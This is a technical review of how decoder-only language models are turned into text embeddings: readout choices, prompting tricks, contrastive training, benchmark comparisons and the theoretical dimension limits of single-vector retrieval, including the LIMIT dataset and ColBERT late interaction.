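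Chowdhury found the same U shape in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model with 2,048 tokens of input. Removing its position encoding, which favors nearby tokens in many trained models, made almost no difference. The trained version kept the overall shape but had sharp peaks at the boundaries between documents. These results mean training can't be the only reason models favor recent tokens. Barbero and colleagues had suggested that models learn to do this because recent tokens help most in predicting the next word. Chowdhury points out that this kind of sensitivity does not directly measure how well a model can retrieve information from a given place.

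In trained models, the balance between the two ends of the prompt depends on how much of each layer's output comes from attention rather than the residual stream. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) showed that the causal mask favors early tokens more as layers accumulate, and that position encodings partly offset this. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) added a separate estimate of attention's share at each layer. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance between predicted and measured influence was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for a theory that ignored the residual stream.

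Barbero and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the last vector of an infinitely deep transformer depends only on the first token. Herasimchyk and colleagues show that this collapse happens if and only if the attention shares of all the layers add up to infinity. Real models have a finite number of layers, and the measured influence on their last vector is spread over the whole text.

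### Bounds for the last token and the mean

The limit on the average's sensitivity in *Hierarchical Token Prepending*, described earlier, is an extension of the bound of Barbero and colleagues. To get the matrix of path weights *A*, the paper divides each layer's weights so that every row adds up to one, and multiplies the resulting matrices together. Side by side, the bounds for the two readouts are

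- last token: ‖∂*y*ₙ/∂*v*ᵢ‖ ≤ *K* *A*ₙᵢ
- mean: ‖∂*ȳ*/∂*v*ᵢ‖ ≤ (*K*/*n*) Σⱼ *A*ⱼᵢ

where *ȳ* is the average of the final vectors *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ, and *K* collects the constants for normalization and the feed-forward networks. *K* usually grows with the number of layers and is the same in both bounds.

The paper argues that the mean is safer because it adds up a token's influence on every position, whereas last-token readout relies on one entry of *A* that can shrink quickly with depth. The bounds give only limited support for this. Each row of *A* sums to one, so either bound sums to *K* over all the input tokens. Averaging therefore changes which tokens can have influence without raising the total limit. For the final token, the limit is *n* times lower under averaging than under last-token readout.

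The argument also fails in the limiting case that the paper uses to illustrate it. If every row of *A* has become (1, 0, …, 0), then all the final vectors, including the last, depend only on the first token, and so does their average.

An upper bound on sensitivity does not prove that anything is lost, because the true sensitivity can be far below the bound for one readout and close to it for the other. A small change in a vector can still identify a word if a decoder can detect it, and a large change may be useless for comparing meanings. The search results are much better evidence for the mean than the theorem is.

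### Asking for the meaning in one word

The simplest remedy is to prompt the model so that the best next token is a word that sums up the text. Jiang and colleagues' method, PromptEOL (for "explicit one-word limitation"), places the text in the template *This sentence: "[text]" means in one word: "* and keeps the vector at the final quotation mark. Because that vector is used to predict the summary word, it has to contain something about the text's overall meaning. The open quotation mark makes the model unlikely to predict punctuation instead.

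Jiang and colleagues got the idea from a result with BERT, a model that fills in blanks. They asked BERT to complete a sentence about what a text meant, and compared texts using the vector at the blank. The resulting similarity scores had a correlation of 73.44 with human ratings, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Without the period after the blank, the correlation was 33.89. Jiang and colleagues think the period limited BERT to a one-word answer. BERT can also fill a blank at the very end with punctuation, which doesn't reflect the text's meaning.

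A larger model does not necessarily give better vectors. Even with an example in the prompt, the 66-billion-parameter version of OPT, a family of open models from Meta, did worse on similarity tasks than the 6.7-billion-parameter version. The method is also sensitive to the prompt's wording, as Springer and colleagues found.

### Repeating the text

A one-word prompt changes the purpose of the last vector, but the model still builds that vector from earlier ones with incomplete context. Springer and colleagues use these sentences to show the problem:

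- She loves summer but dislikes the heat.
- She loves summer for the warm evenings.
- Summer is her favorite but not the temp.

The first and third sentences are closest in meaning. But the vectors for "She loves summer" are identical in the first two, because the causal mask prevents those tokens from attending to the rest of the sentence. Averaging the token vectors therefore overestimates how similar the first two sentences are.

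Echo embeddings give the model the text twice, with an instruction such as "rewrite the sentence", and average only the vectors of the second copy, where each token can attend to the whole first copy. To test this, Springer and colleagues compared sentences with the same first half, averaging only that half's vectors from the second copy. These averages were usually closer when the second halves meant the same thing, so the early tokens' vectors contained information from later tokens.

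*Hierarchical Token Prepending* blocked different attention paths in echo embeddings to test why repeating the text helps. With no paths blocked, echo embeddings scored 68.00 on similarity tasks. The score fell to 54.25 when the second copy could not attend to the first, but only to 67.89 when the researchers instead blocked what they call forward attention. The benefit thus comes from the second copy's access to the first, not from having more tokens to average.

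Repeating the text helps last-token readout much less than it helps the mean. In Mistral-7B, repetition raised the average benchmark score from 45.88 to 55.07 for the mean, but only from 32.52 to 36.60 for the last token. The last token could already attend to the whole text, and its vector is still used to predict what comes next after the second copy. In the search comparison with Mistral-7B, repetition also took four times the memory and 3.45 times the time of a plain average.

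### Copying summaries to the front

*Token Prepending* (Fu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) gives early tokens access to later text without repeating the text. The method adds a placeholder token before the text. After each of the first several layers, it copies the last token's vector into the placeholder's position, so every token can read this summary at the next layer. The remaining layers run as usual. The method needs no training and adds about 4 percent to the running time.

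With Llama-2-7B and the one-word prompt, the average similarity score rose from 70.03 to 77.19. Much of this gain probably came from the choice of layer. Fu and colleagues took their vectors from layer 27 of 32 because the last layer is the most specialized for next-token prediction. *ReverseEOL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 74.88 using layer 27 without the placeholder. The copied summary would then account for about 2 of the 7 points.

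A single placeholder also has to summarize the whole text, however long it is. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* instead uses one summary per sentence. Between layers, it copies the vector at the end of each sentence into a placeholder before that sentence, and copies all these summaries into a block at the front. A token in the first sentence can then attend to a separate summary of each later sentence. Finally, the method averages the token vectors.

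On Mistral-7B, this method raised the search score from 42.10 to 46.67 on SciFact and from 9.03 to 15.51 on NFCorpus, and took 18 percent more time than a plain average. On SciFact, the gain is much smaller than the gap between the average's score and the last token's, but on NFCorpus the two are about the same size. On short sentences, the method's similarity score was 53.64, lower than the one-word prompt's 67.89.

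### Reading the text backward

Lin and colleagues run the model a second time with the words in reverse order. The vector at "is" can draw on earlier words but not later ones, so it can use "dog" in "The little dog is chasing a cat" and "cat" in "cat a chasing is dog little The". The second prompt tells the model that the sentence is reversed and again asks for its meaning in one word. They average the two last-token vectors to get the final embedding.

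| Vectors from Llama-2-7B | Similarity score |
|---|---|
| Normal order | 74.88 |
| Reversed order | 71.30 |
| Random order | 65.70 |
| Normal and reversed, averaged | 78.69 |
| Normal and random, averaged | 76.74 |

Averaging vectors from two different prompts in normal word order helped less, and sometimes did worse than the better prompt alone. The improvement therefore comes largely from the new word order rather than from a second vector.

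Reversal may also reduce position bias. Lin and colleagues found that the last token spread its attention over positions in almost the same way whether the text was in its original order or reversed. Words near the beginning in one order are near the end in the other, so averaging the two directions balances the attention they receive. The method roughly doubles the running time.

The fairly high score for random order shows that a model can do well on this benchmark mostly by recognizing which words are present. The benchmark is therefore a weak test of whether a vector contains the relations between those words.

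### When the last token beats the average

Lin and colleagues report that last-token readout works better than averaging, which seems to contradict the search results above. Most of the difference comes from the prompt. The table gives their similarity scores for Llama-2-7B.

| Input | Last token | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 31.88 | 47.06 |
| One-word prompt | 74.88 | 51.51 |

The plain-text scores may come from a different layer, but that is unlikely to account for a gain of 43 points. The causal mask explains why the mean improves so little. The words "means in one word" come after the text, so they can't change the text's own token vectors, only those at the end of the prompt, including the one that last-token readout keeps.

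With the one-word prompt, the last token also did better than the mean on other tasks, averaging 44.57 against 40.82 across 32 datasets. For search alone, it scored 26.92 against 20.96. The mean was better at judging whether two texts form a matching pair, such as duplicate questions (66.19 against 62.36).

The two papers still disagree about how well the one-word prompt works for search. With Mistral-7B and a copied summary at the front, *Hierarchical Token Prepending* reports 8.38 on SciFact, while Lin and colleagues report 48.84. They used different model versions, layers and prompts. The prompt in *Hierarchical Token Prepending*, "The sentence means {text} in one word.", ends with a period, so the last token does not lead directly into a one-word answer. The method is sensitive to wording, so the wording could explain much of the gap.

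Length matters as well. Lin and colleagues cut all texts to 512 tokens. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* also tested search in long documents, with a prompt that ended in "means in one word:". These are the averages over its four tasks for Gemma2-9B:

| Readout | First 512 tokens | Up to 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 24.3 | 34.5 |
| Sentence summaries, then mean | 25.9 | 35.7 |
| Last token after one-word prompt | 22.5 | 18.5 |

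With 512 tokens, the last token's vector did nearly as well as the mean vector. With more text, the mean improved but the last token's vector did worse, even though the extra text could contain the answer to the query. Mistral-7B did not show the same drop, but its one-word scores were very low at both lengths. A single word can describe a sentence about a jockey quite well, but it leaves out most of what someone might search for in a document of several thousand words.

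## How trained embedding models choose a readout

Vectors from an ordinary language model work poorly for search with any readout, because next-token training never compares two texts. Contrastive training adds this comparison. Developers collect pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it, and use their chosen readout to turn each text into one vector. They then adjust the network so that each vector is closer to its partner than to the vectors of other texts. Because the loss depends only on these final vectors, the network learns to put the information the task needs into them.

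### The contrastive loss

Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini Embedding 2*, use a common form of the loss. For one query, it is

*L* = −log [ exp(*s*⁺/*τ*) / (exp(*s*⁺/*τ*) + Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ/*τ*)) ].

*s*⁺ is the cosine similarity between the query and its matching text, *s*ⱼ is the similarity between the query and wrong text *j*, and *τ* is a small constant. Most wrong texts are the matches for other queries in the same training batch. Developers often add hard negatives, which are wrong texts that look relevant.

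Suppose *τ* is 0.05, the match has a similarity of 0.8, a hard negative 0.7 and an unrelated text 0.3. The fraction is then 1/(1 + e⁻² + e⁻¹⁰) ≈ 0.88, and the loss is 0.127. At these values, the loss is about 3,000 times more sensitive to the hard negative's similarity than to the unrelated text's. If training lowers the hard negative's similarity to 0.6, the loss falls to 0.018.

If the match and a wrong text had the same vector, the fraction could never exceed one half, and the loss could never fall below log 2 ≈ 0.69. Contrastive training therefore penalizes a shared vector whenever one text is a right answer and the other a wrong one, whereas next-token training lets two texts share a final vector without penalty if the same words are likely to come next. Contrastive training still doesn't push the network to preserve details that never affect which text matches.

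The readout determines how the training correction reaches the tokens. With mean pooling, each of the *n* token vectors in the last layer receives 1/*n* of the correction. With last-token readout, only the final position receives a correction in that layer, and earlier positions receive theirs through attention in the layers below. The network then learns to move useful information to the final position.

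In 2019, Nils Reimers and Iryna Gurevych published Sentence-BERT, an early success of training on text pairs. They fine-tuned BERT on pairs of sentences so that sentences with similar meanings would have similar vectors. Most recent embedding models start from much larger decoder-only models, so their developers have to decide how to handle the causal mask as well as which readout to use.

### Readouts in current models

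Google's Gemini Embedding 2, from May 2026, has no causal mask, although its weights come from the Gemini language model. Every token can therefore attend to the whole input, which may mix text, images, audio and video. The model averages the final token vectors and multiplies the average by a learned matrix to get an embedding of 3,072 numbers.

In *EmbeddingGemma 2*, Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026) describe a much smaller open model from October 2026 with the same kind of readout. They took a decoder-only Gemma 4 model, removed its causal mask and added mean pooling and a learned matrix. They first trained it to reproduce the vectors of Gemini Embedding 2, then switched to a contrastive loss. In a test with an intermediate version, further imitation training left the score on image, video and page-search tasks at 52.3, while the contrastive stage raised it to 55.5. That stage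 also added new data and other loss terms, so the contrastive loss may not account for the whole gain.

The model also supports shorter embeddings, because its developers applied the loss separately to the first 128, 256 and 512 of the embedding's 768 numbers. On code search and related tasks, the full vector scored 78.7, the first 256 numbers 76.2 and the first 128 numbers 71.4, so a third of the vector is enough for most of the full performance.

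Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *KaLM-Embedding-V2*, likewise removed the causal mask from a small Qwen2 model and averaged its token vectors. When they kept the mask, the average English score fell only from 69.33 to 68.94, and the Chinese score from 70.93 to 70.50. So after enough contrastive training, an average can work well even if early tokens cannot attend to later text.

Alibaba's Qwen3 Embedding models, from 2025, keep the causal mask and use the vector of an end-of-sequence token, a special token that the software adds after the text. KaLM-Embedding-V2.5, an improved version of the KaLM model, was trained to reproduce the similarity scores of one of these models. It could use a different readout because the loss for matching those scores, like the contrastive loss, depends only on the final embeddings.

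Nvidia's NV-Embed removes the language model's causal mask and adds an attention layer on top. This layer transforms the token vectors before the model pools them into one. Unlike a plain average, it can learn during contrastive training which features to emphasize.

### Causal2Vec

*Causal2Vec* keeps the causal mask but gives every token access to a summary of the whole text. A separate encoder with 110 million parameters and no causal mask first processes the text and averages its token vectors. A small network converts this average into an input vector for the language model, called the contextual token, which is placed before the text. The final embedding concatenates the language model's last-layer vectors at the contextual token and the end-of-sequence token, so it is twice the usual length.

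The mask prevents the vector at the contextual token from drawing on the text that follows. Its information about the text comes from the small encoder, so words at the end of the text have no special influence on it. In a test of this, adding irrelevant text to the end of the inputs lowered the search score of an ordinary Mistral-7B embedding model with last-token readout by 5.42 points, from 49.44, and that of Causal2Vec by 3.25, from 50.81.

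On 30 benchmark datasets, the contextual token raised the Mistral-7B score from 64.84 to 65.44, and adding its vector to the final embedding raised it to 65.85. Joining the small encoder's embedding to the language model's gave only 65.02, so most of the gain depends on giving the language model the contextual token as input. Using two, four or eight contextual tokens gave slightly lower scores than using one, and the researchers suggest that the extra tokens were redundant.

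Causal2Vec argues against removing the causal mask because a model learned to work with it during its original training. Removing the mask lowered the scores of most models in its tests, with Mistral-7B as the exception. This seems to conflict with the small gain in KaLM. One possible reason is that KaLM had more training in which to adapt to the change. It first trained on about 470 million samples, while the Causal2Vec experiments used about 1.5 million.

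### Benchmark scores

The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) combines tests of search, classification, clustering and sentence similarity. The English scores below are from its public leaderboard in September 2025, except the Causal2Vec score, which is from its paper. The multilingual scores are from Google's two 2026 papers. Sizes are the number of parameters each model uses for text.

| Model | Readout | Size | English (56 datasets) | Multilingual |
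|---|---|---|---|---|
| NV-Embed-v2 | Trained attention layer, no mask | 7 billion | 72.31 | – |
| KaLM-Embedding-V2.5 | Mean, no mask | 0.5 billion | 69.33 | – |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | End-of-sequence token, causal mask | 0.6 billion | 66.76 | 64.34 |
| Causal2Vec with Mistral-7B | Contextual and end-of-sequence tokens, causal mask | 7 billion | 66.10 | – |
| Gemini Embedding 2 | Mean, no mask | Not published | – | 69.9 |
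| EmbeddingGemma 2 | Mean, no mask | 0.27 billion | – | 61.36 |

Shanbhogue and colleagues write that Gemini Embedding 2 surpasses the existing models on the leaderboard, but their table for text includes only three other models. Wizwand's collection of published results, *SOTA Multilingual Text Embedding benchmarks and papers with code*, lists a higher multilingual score, 72.3, for a KaLM model with 12 billion parameters. In February 2026, Jina AI claimed that its *jina-embeddings-v5-text-small* had the highest score among multilingual models with fewer than a billion parameters, at 67.7.

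Small differences in these averages mean little. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks, Languages* (2026) points out that the ranking depends heavily on how the scores are combined. For example, EmbeddingGemma 2 scores slightly higher than its predecessor when every dataset counts equally (61.36 against 61.15), but slightly lower when every task type counts equally (53.82 against 54.31).

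The table can't show which readout is best, because the models also differ in size and training data. Causal2Vec, for instance, uses only public search data for training, while many companies also train on private or synthetic data for other tasks.

### Comparisons that change only the readout

Controlled comparisons avoid this problem, but their results conflict. *M3DR* (Kolavi and Jain, 2025) tested readouts in a model that searches images of document pages. *Scaling Multilingual Semantic Search in Uber Eats Delivery* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on restaurant searches, and *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (Yousefiramandi and Cooney, 2026) tested them on sorting patents into categories.

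| Test | Measure | Last token | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page images (ViDoRe v2) | Search quality, 0 to 100 | 49.31 | 35.85 |
| Uber Eats | Right result in the first ten | 49.2% | 11.8% |
| Patents, 5 classes | F1 (accuracy score, 0 to 1) | 0.853 | 0.864 |
| Patents, 14 categories | F1 | 0.866 | 0.851 |

The Uber Eats figure for the last token refers to the end-of-sequence token. Ling and colleagues also tried the token just before it, which they call the last word, and the right result appeared in the top ten only 13.1 percent of the time. That token can attend to nearly the same text, so a lack of context can't explain the drop.

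A better explanation is that the model's original developers had trained it to use the end-of-sequence token. Ling and colleagues report exactly the same figures for that token as for the model before their own fine-tuning, so they apparently switched readouts without retraining. If so, the experiment shows that changing a trained model's readout can ruin its embeddings, but not how well the average would have worked after training.

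Ling and colleagues offer another reason for the gap. Their inputs are structured records with named fields, so the last token may be a punctuation mark, and the average includes many field names and separators. This may contribute, but a model trained with mean pooling could learn to reduce the influence of such tokens.

Yousefiramandi and Cooney trained a separate version of Llama-3.2-3B for each readout, using four random seeds. They kept the original weights fixed and trained small additions to them, along with a classifier that reads the pooled vector. Scores for the mean and last-token readouts differed by only 0.011 on one task and 0.015 on the other, and each readout scored higher on one task. A classifier can learn to ignore irrelevant features in a vector, but cosine similarity includes them all, so they harm search results more.

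They also tried placing a new trainable token before the text and using its final vector as the summary. This scored 0.301 on the 5-class task and zero on the other. They attribute this to too little training, but the causal mask is a simpler explanation, because it makes the first token's vector, and therefore the classifier's prediction, the same for every patent. Causal2Vec also puts its contextual token at the front, but that token works because another encoder has already read the text.

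The page-image result is harder to explain. Before contrastive training, averages usually give better search results than last-token vectors. In Kolavi and Jain's trained model, last-token vectors do better, and the gap is far larger than the few points by which checkpoints varied in a related training run. They think decoder-only models put a summary in the final vector, and that averaging dilutes important details. Contrastive training would strengthen that summary, since it rewards the model for gathering the whole input at the final position, the only one that can draw on all of it.

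But the mask alone probably doesn't explain a 13-point difference, because it lowered KaLM's score by less than half a point. Kolavi and Jain describe these tests as small preliminary runs, with about 45,000 image-text pairs. An average may need more training to overcome the mask. Their task also differs from ordinary text search because it matches short written queries to images of 256 tokens each.

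For an existing model, the practical rule is to use the readout its developers trained it with. For a new model, the evidence favors the last token if the causal mask is kept and training is short. Without the mask, or with a lot of training, the choice seems to matter much less.

### What it means for two embeddings to be close

When two embeddings are close, the model treats the texts as a match, and what counts as a match depends on its training pairs. Uber Eats trained its model mainly on searches paired with the stores or dishes that people clicked on, or the groceries they added to their carts. A high similarity between a search and a restaurant therefore means that people who make such searches tend to choose such restaurants. In a model trained on questions and answers, a question can be close to its answer even though the two texts don't mean the same thing.

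Closeness also doesn't show that two texts agree. Suppose one passage concludes that a drug reduces deaths and another concludes that it doesn't. Both are good results for the question "Does the drug reduce deaths?", so training may pull both passages' vectors toward the question's vector. If each has a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the question, their similarity to each other must be at least 2 × 0.9² − 1 = 0.62.

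A similarity score has no fixed meaning across models. Adding the same amount to every similarity doesn't change the loss, because the extra factor cancels out of the fraction in the formula. For example, similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 give the same loss, 0.127, as 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3. The standard loss therefore trains a model to rank texts, and a similarity of 0.8 may be ordinary in one model and exceptional in another.

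Schechter Vera and colleagues added terms to their loss to make similarity values easier to interpret. One term penalizes the squared similarity between unrelated texts, which pushes their embeddings toward right angles. Random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.04, positive or negative. The penalty makes a similarity cutoff more useful within that model, but a user would still need to choose the cutoff with examples from their task.

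Comparing embeddings also requires the same model and the right instructions. Many embedding models take a short task description before the text, and changing that description can change the vector. EmbeddingGemma 2, for example, has one format for search queries and another for documents. Vectors from unrelated models do not share coordinates, so their cosine similarity is meaningless unless someone first translates one set into the other's space.

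### Splitting long documents

A long document can contain the answer to a query and still have a low similarity to it. If a document's embedding is the average of the embeddings of ten unrelated sections, the formula of Gao and colleagues gives each section a cosine similarity of only about 0.32 to the document. Even when a query's vector exactly matches one section, the document would rank below a short text with a similarity of 0.4. If the search system gives each section its own vector, the matching section has a similarity of 1 to the query.

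A real model reads the sections together and can learn to preserve what people are likely to search for, so the loss may be smaller. But a test with video suggests that length can still be a problem. When Schechter Vera and colleagues raised the limit from 280 to 560 tokens per frame, the score on video tasks fell from 48.5 to 46.5, even though the model had more visual detail. They think the long input diluted both attention and the average. The unfamiliar length may also have contributed, because 32 frames at the higher limit can take up 17,920 tokens, more than twice the longest input in training.

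Input limits are a more basic reason to split documents, because text past the limit has no effect on the embedding. The Uber Eats system cuts each document off at 1,024 tokens, and Jina AI's model accepts up to about 32,000, which is still too short for most books. Splitting also lets a search return only the relevant passage, so a person or language model has less to read.

The pieces lose context, however. A paragraph that begins "She resigned two years later" may not contain the name someone searches for, and an answer may begin in one piece and end in the next. Developers can let neighboring pieces overlap or add the document's title to each one, and EmbeddingGemma 2's document format has a field for the title. Smaller pieces also take more storage. A document of 100,000 tokens, cut into pieces of 500 without overlap, needs 200 vectors instead of one.

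## When one vector per document is not enough for search

Splitting a long document gives a search system more vectors to match, but each piece still has only one. The system computes these vectors in advance. When a query arrives, it computes the query's vector *u* and scores each document vector *v* by the inner product *u*·*v*, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. If all vectors have length one, the inner product equals their cosine similarity. The system returns the *k* documents with the highest scores.

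A table with one row per query and one column per document can record the right answers, with a 1 for each relevant document and a 0 for the rest. The query and document vectors match the table if, in every row, the documents marked 1 score higher than those marked 0. When vectors have few dimensions, some tables are impossible to match, however good the model is.

### Four documents in two and three dimensions

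Suppose four documents have unit vectors pointing north, east, south and west in a plane, and each of the six possible pairs of documents is the right answer to some query.

| North | East | South | West | Query vector that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Northeast |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Southeast |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Southwest |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Northwest |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | None |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | None |

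A query that points northeast gives north and east a score of 0.71 and south and west a score of −0.71. But no query can rank north and south as the top two. Their vectors are opposites, so their scores always add up to zero, and so do the scores of east and west. If north and south both scored higher than east and west, their total would have to be higher too.

Moving the documents around the circle doesn't help. The lines that join opposite documents always cross, and the score at the crossing point lies between the scores at the two ends of each line. So the two documents in one opposite pair can't both score higher than both documents in the other.

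A third dimension solves the problem. The four documents can have the vectors (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), each divided by √3. With the query (1, 0, 0), the first two documents score 0.58 and the other two score −0.58. Queries in the other five directions along the axes pick out the other five pairs.

### How many dimensions a collection needs

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, generalize this to *n* documents. They require that every set of *k* documents be the top result for some query, and that the lowest score in the set exceed the highest score outside it by at least 2*γ*. The number *γ* is the margin. If C(*n*, *k*) is the number of such sets, then

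C(*n*, *k*) ≤ (1 + 1/*γ*)ᵈ, and so *d* ≥ log C(*n*, *k*) / log(1 + 1/*γ*).

The proof is a ball-packing argument. Take two queries with different top sets, a document *i* that is only in the first set, and a document *j* that is only in the second. Document *i* scores at least 2*γ* above *j* for the first query and at least 2*γ* below it for the second. Since document vectors have length one, the two query vectors must be at least 2*γ* apart. Balls of radius *γ* around all the query vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + *γ*. The larger ball has ((1 + *γ*)/*γ*)ᵈ times the volume of a small one, so there can be at most that many queries with different top sets.

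With a margin of 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider typical of real models, embeddings of a million documents need at least 12 dimensions for search to be able to return every possible pair, 425 for every set of 100, and 3,296 for every set of 1,000. For sets of 1,000 from 100 million documents, the minimum is 5,217, while the largest embeddings in common research use have about 4,096 dimensions. The true requirement can be higher than the formula's minimum. For the four documents above, with the margin of 0.58 from the three-dimensional solution, the formula gives a minimum of two dimensions, but two are not enough.

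The first version of the paper had no margin and used sign rank instead. The sign rank of a relevance table is the smallest rank of any table of real numbers that is positive where a document is relevant to a query and negative where it is not. The number of dimensions needed is either the sign rank or one less. This argument turned out to be much weaker, because the sign rank is at most 2*k* + 1 when each query has at most *k* relevant documents, no matter how many documents there are. Archish S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* that five dimensions are therefore enough for every pair of documents.

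Their proof shows how to build the vectors. Number the documents and give document *j* the vector (1, *j*, *j*², *j*³, *j*⁴). A query's five numbers then work as the coefficients of a polynomial, and its score for document *j* is the polynomial's value at *j*. To find documents 3 and 7, use

−(*j* − 2.5)(*j* − 3.5)(*j* − 6.5)(*j* − 7.5),

which is positive at 3 and 7 and negative at every other whole number.

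Such vectors are useless in practice because the scores are almost tied once the vectors are scaled to length one. For 50,000 documents and *k* = 2, this construction guarantees a margin of about 7 × 10⁻²¹, according to a formula in Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic can't register a difference that small. This is why the current version of Weller and colleagues' paper requires a margin.

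Bangachev and colleagues also found that the best possible margin in a large collection is about 1/(2√*k*), and that reaching a margin of that size for every set of *k* documents takes a number of dimensions proportional to *k* log(*n*/*k*), where *n* is the number of documents in the collection. For sets of ten, going from a million documents to a billion raises this by only 60 percent, so the number of documents to retrieve matters far more than the size of the collection. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* that the dimension needed without a margin depends only on *k*.

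Weller and colleagues also looked for the limit by experiment, adjusting the query and document vectors directly by gradient descent, without text or a language model. They added documents until the search could no longer get every pair right. This first failed at 10 documents in 4 dimensions, 47 in 12 and 626 in 45. A curve fitted to these results puts the limit for 4,096 dimensions at 250 million documents. But the polynomial vectors work for any number of documents in five dimensions, where the experiment failed at 14. The experiment therefore measures what one training method can find. Bangachev and colleagues found that another loss function succeeded in far fewer dimensions.

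### The LIMIT dataset

To test real models, Weller and colleagues built LIMIT, a collection of 50,000 short profiles of invented people. Each profile lists things the person likes, such as quokkas and apples, chosen from 1,850 possibilities. The 1,000 queries have the form "Who likes quokkas?", and each has exactly two right answers. All the right answers come from the same 46 people, who can be paired in 1,035 ways, so nearly every pair is the answer to some query. A small version of the dataset contains only these 46 profiles.

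The table gives the percentage of right answers that appear among the first results. The first three systems use one vector per text. GTE-ModernColBERT uses late interaction between token vectors. BM25, a standard method from the 1990s, matches words and gives rare ones more weight.

| System | All profiles, first 2 | All profiles, first 100 | 46 profiles, first 2 | 46 profiles, first 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
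| Qwen3 Embedding (4,096 numbers) | 0.8 | 4.8 | 19.0 | 73.8 |
| Gemini Embedding (3,072) | 1.6 | 10.0 | 33.7 | 87.9 |
| Promptriever (4,096) | 3.0 | 18.9 | 54.3 | 97.7 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 23.1 | 54.8 | 83.5 | 99.1 |
| BM25 | 85.7 | 93.6 | 97.8 | 100.0 |

On the small version, ranking the documents at random would put 4 percent of the right answers in the top two and 43 percent in the top 20.

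BM25 does well because the query and the right profiles contain the same word. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small version's profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by 89 percent and Qwen3's by 39 percent. BM25 then did worse than most of the single-vector models.

### Why single-vector models fail on LIMIT

A shortage of dimensions does not explain these scores. Besides the five-dimensional solution, which has a tiny margin, S and colleagues describe a simple one with a usable margin. Each of the 1,850 items gets its own coordinate, and a profile's vector is the sum of its items' vectors, rescaled to length one. With 48 items per profile, a query for one item scores 1/√48 ≈ 0.14 for everyone who likes it and exactly zero for everyone else. This solution needs 1,850 dimensions, fewer than half of Qwen3's 4,096.

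Even existing models' document vectors are good enough for LIMIT. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, kept a model's document vectors fixed and used the right answers to search for the best vector for each query. They found a perfect vector for every LIMIT query, both with a Qwen3 model and with DistilBERT, a small model whose vectors have 768 numbers. The models fail because they don't turn the query's text into such a vector.

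It is less clear whether more training would fix this. Weller and colleagues trained a model on similar queries about other items, and it still put at most 2.8 percent of the right answers in its top ten results. Training on the test queries raised this to over 98 percent, even with 32-dimensional vectors. They concluded that unfamiliar text was not the problem. S and colleagues disagree, since real documents are rarely lists of 48 unrelated items. They trained a small Qwen3 model on some of LIMIT's queries, and its score on the rest rose from about 1 to 40 percent.

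The second experiment was easier because the same 46 people were the answers to both the training and test queries. A model could improve by learning to rank those 46 ahead of everyone else. This model apparently did, since all the right answers were in its first 50 results. Ranking the 46 first, in random order, would put 22 percent of the right answers in the first ten results, so this shortcut could account for about half of the model's score. When Wikum and colleagues trained a larger Qwen3 model on part of LIMIT, it got every training query right but placed only 6.8 percent of the right answers to new queries in the first two results, slightly more than the 4.3 percent expected from the shortcut alone.

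Wikum and colleagues also prove that finding a good query model can be very hard even when a small one exists. In their constructed task, changing one keyword in a query can change the answer completely. Any method that learns only from averages over the training data needs exponentially many steps to do better than chance. The proof does not cover methods that examine individual examples, and one such method can solve the task quickly with simple algebra. Real queries are also rarely this sensitive to a single keyword.

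LIMIT is also artificial in how much its answers overlap. On a measure of how many relevant documents queries share, it scores 28, while four other datasets score below 0.6. Scores on ordinary benchmarks don't predict scores on LIMIT. Of six single-vector models, Qwen3 did best on BEIR, a standard collection of search tasks, and second worst on LIMIT. Weller and colleagues reply that the ordinary benchmarks are too narrow. One benchmark has 3,357 queries, such as "Novels from 1849 or George Sand novels", and they cover almost none of the sets that people could request by combining categories. Search systems will have to return more unusual combinations of documents as people and AI agents send them more complicated requests.

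### How late interaction scores a document

ColBERT, which Omar Khattab and Matei Zaharia introduced in 2020, matches tokens in the same way as the late-interaction encoder of Kulumba and colleagues. Its score, MaxSim, is the sum of each query token's largest inner product with any document token, or Σᵢ maxⱼ *q*ᵢ·*d*ⱼ. Suppose the query is "river flood", the document is "the Thames overflowed", each word is one token, and the inner products are as follows.

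| | the | Thames | overflowed | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| flood | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The MaxSim score is 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. The inner product of the two average vectors, before any rescaling, is the average of all six numbers, or 0.38. If the document had 97 more tokens unrelated to the query, with inner products of zero, the average would fall to about 0.01, but the MaxSim score would still be 1.5.

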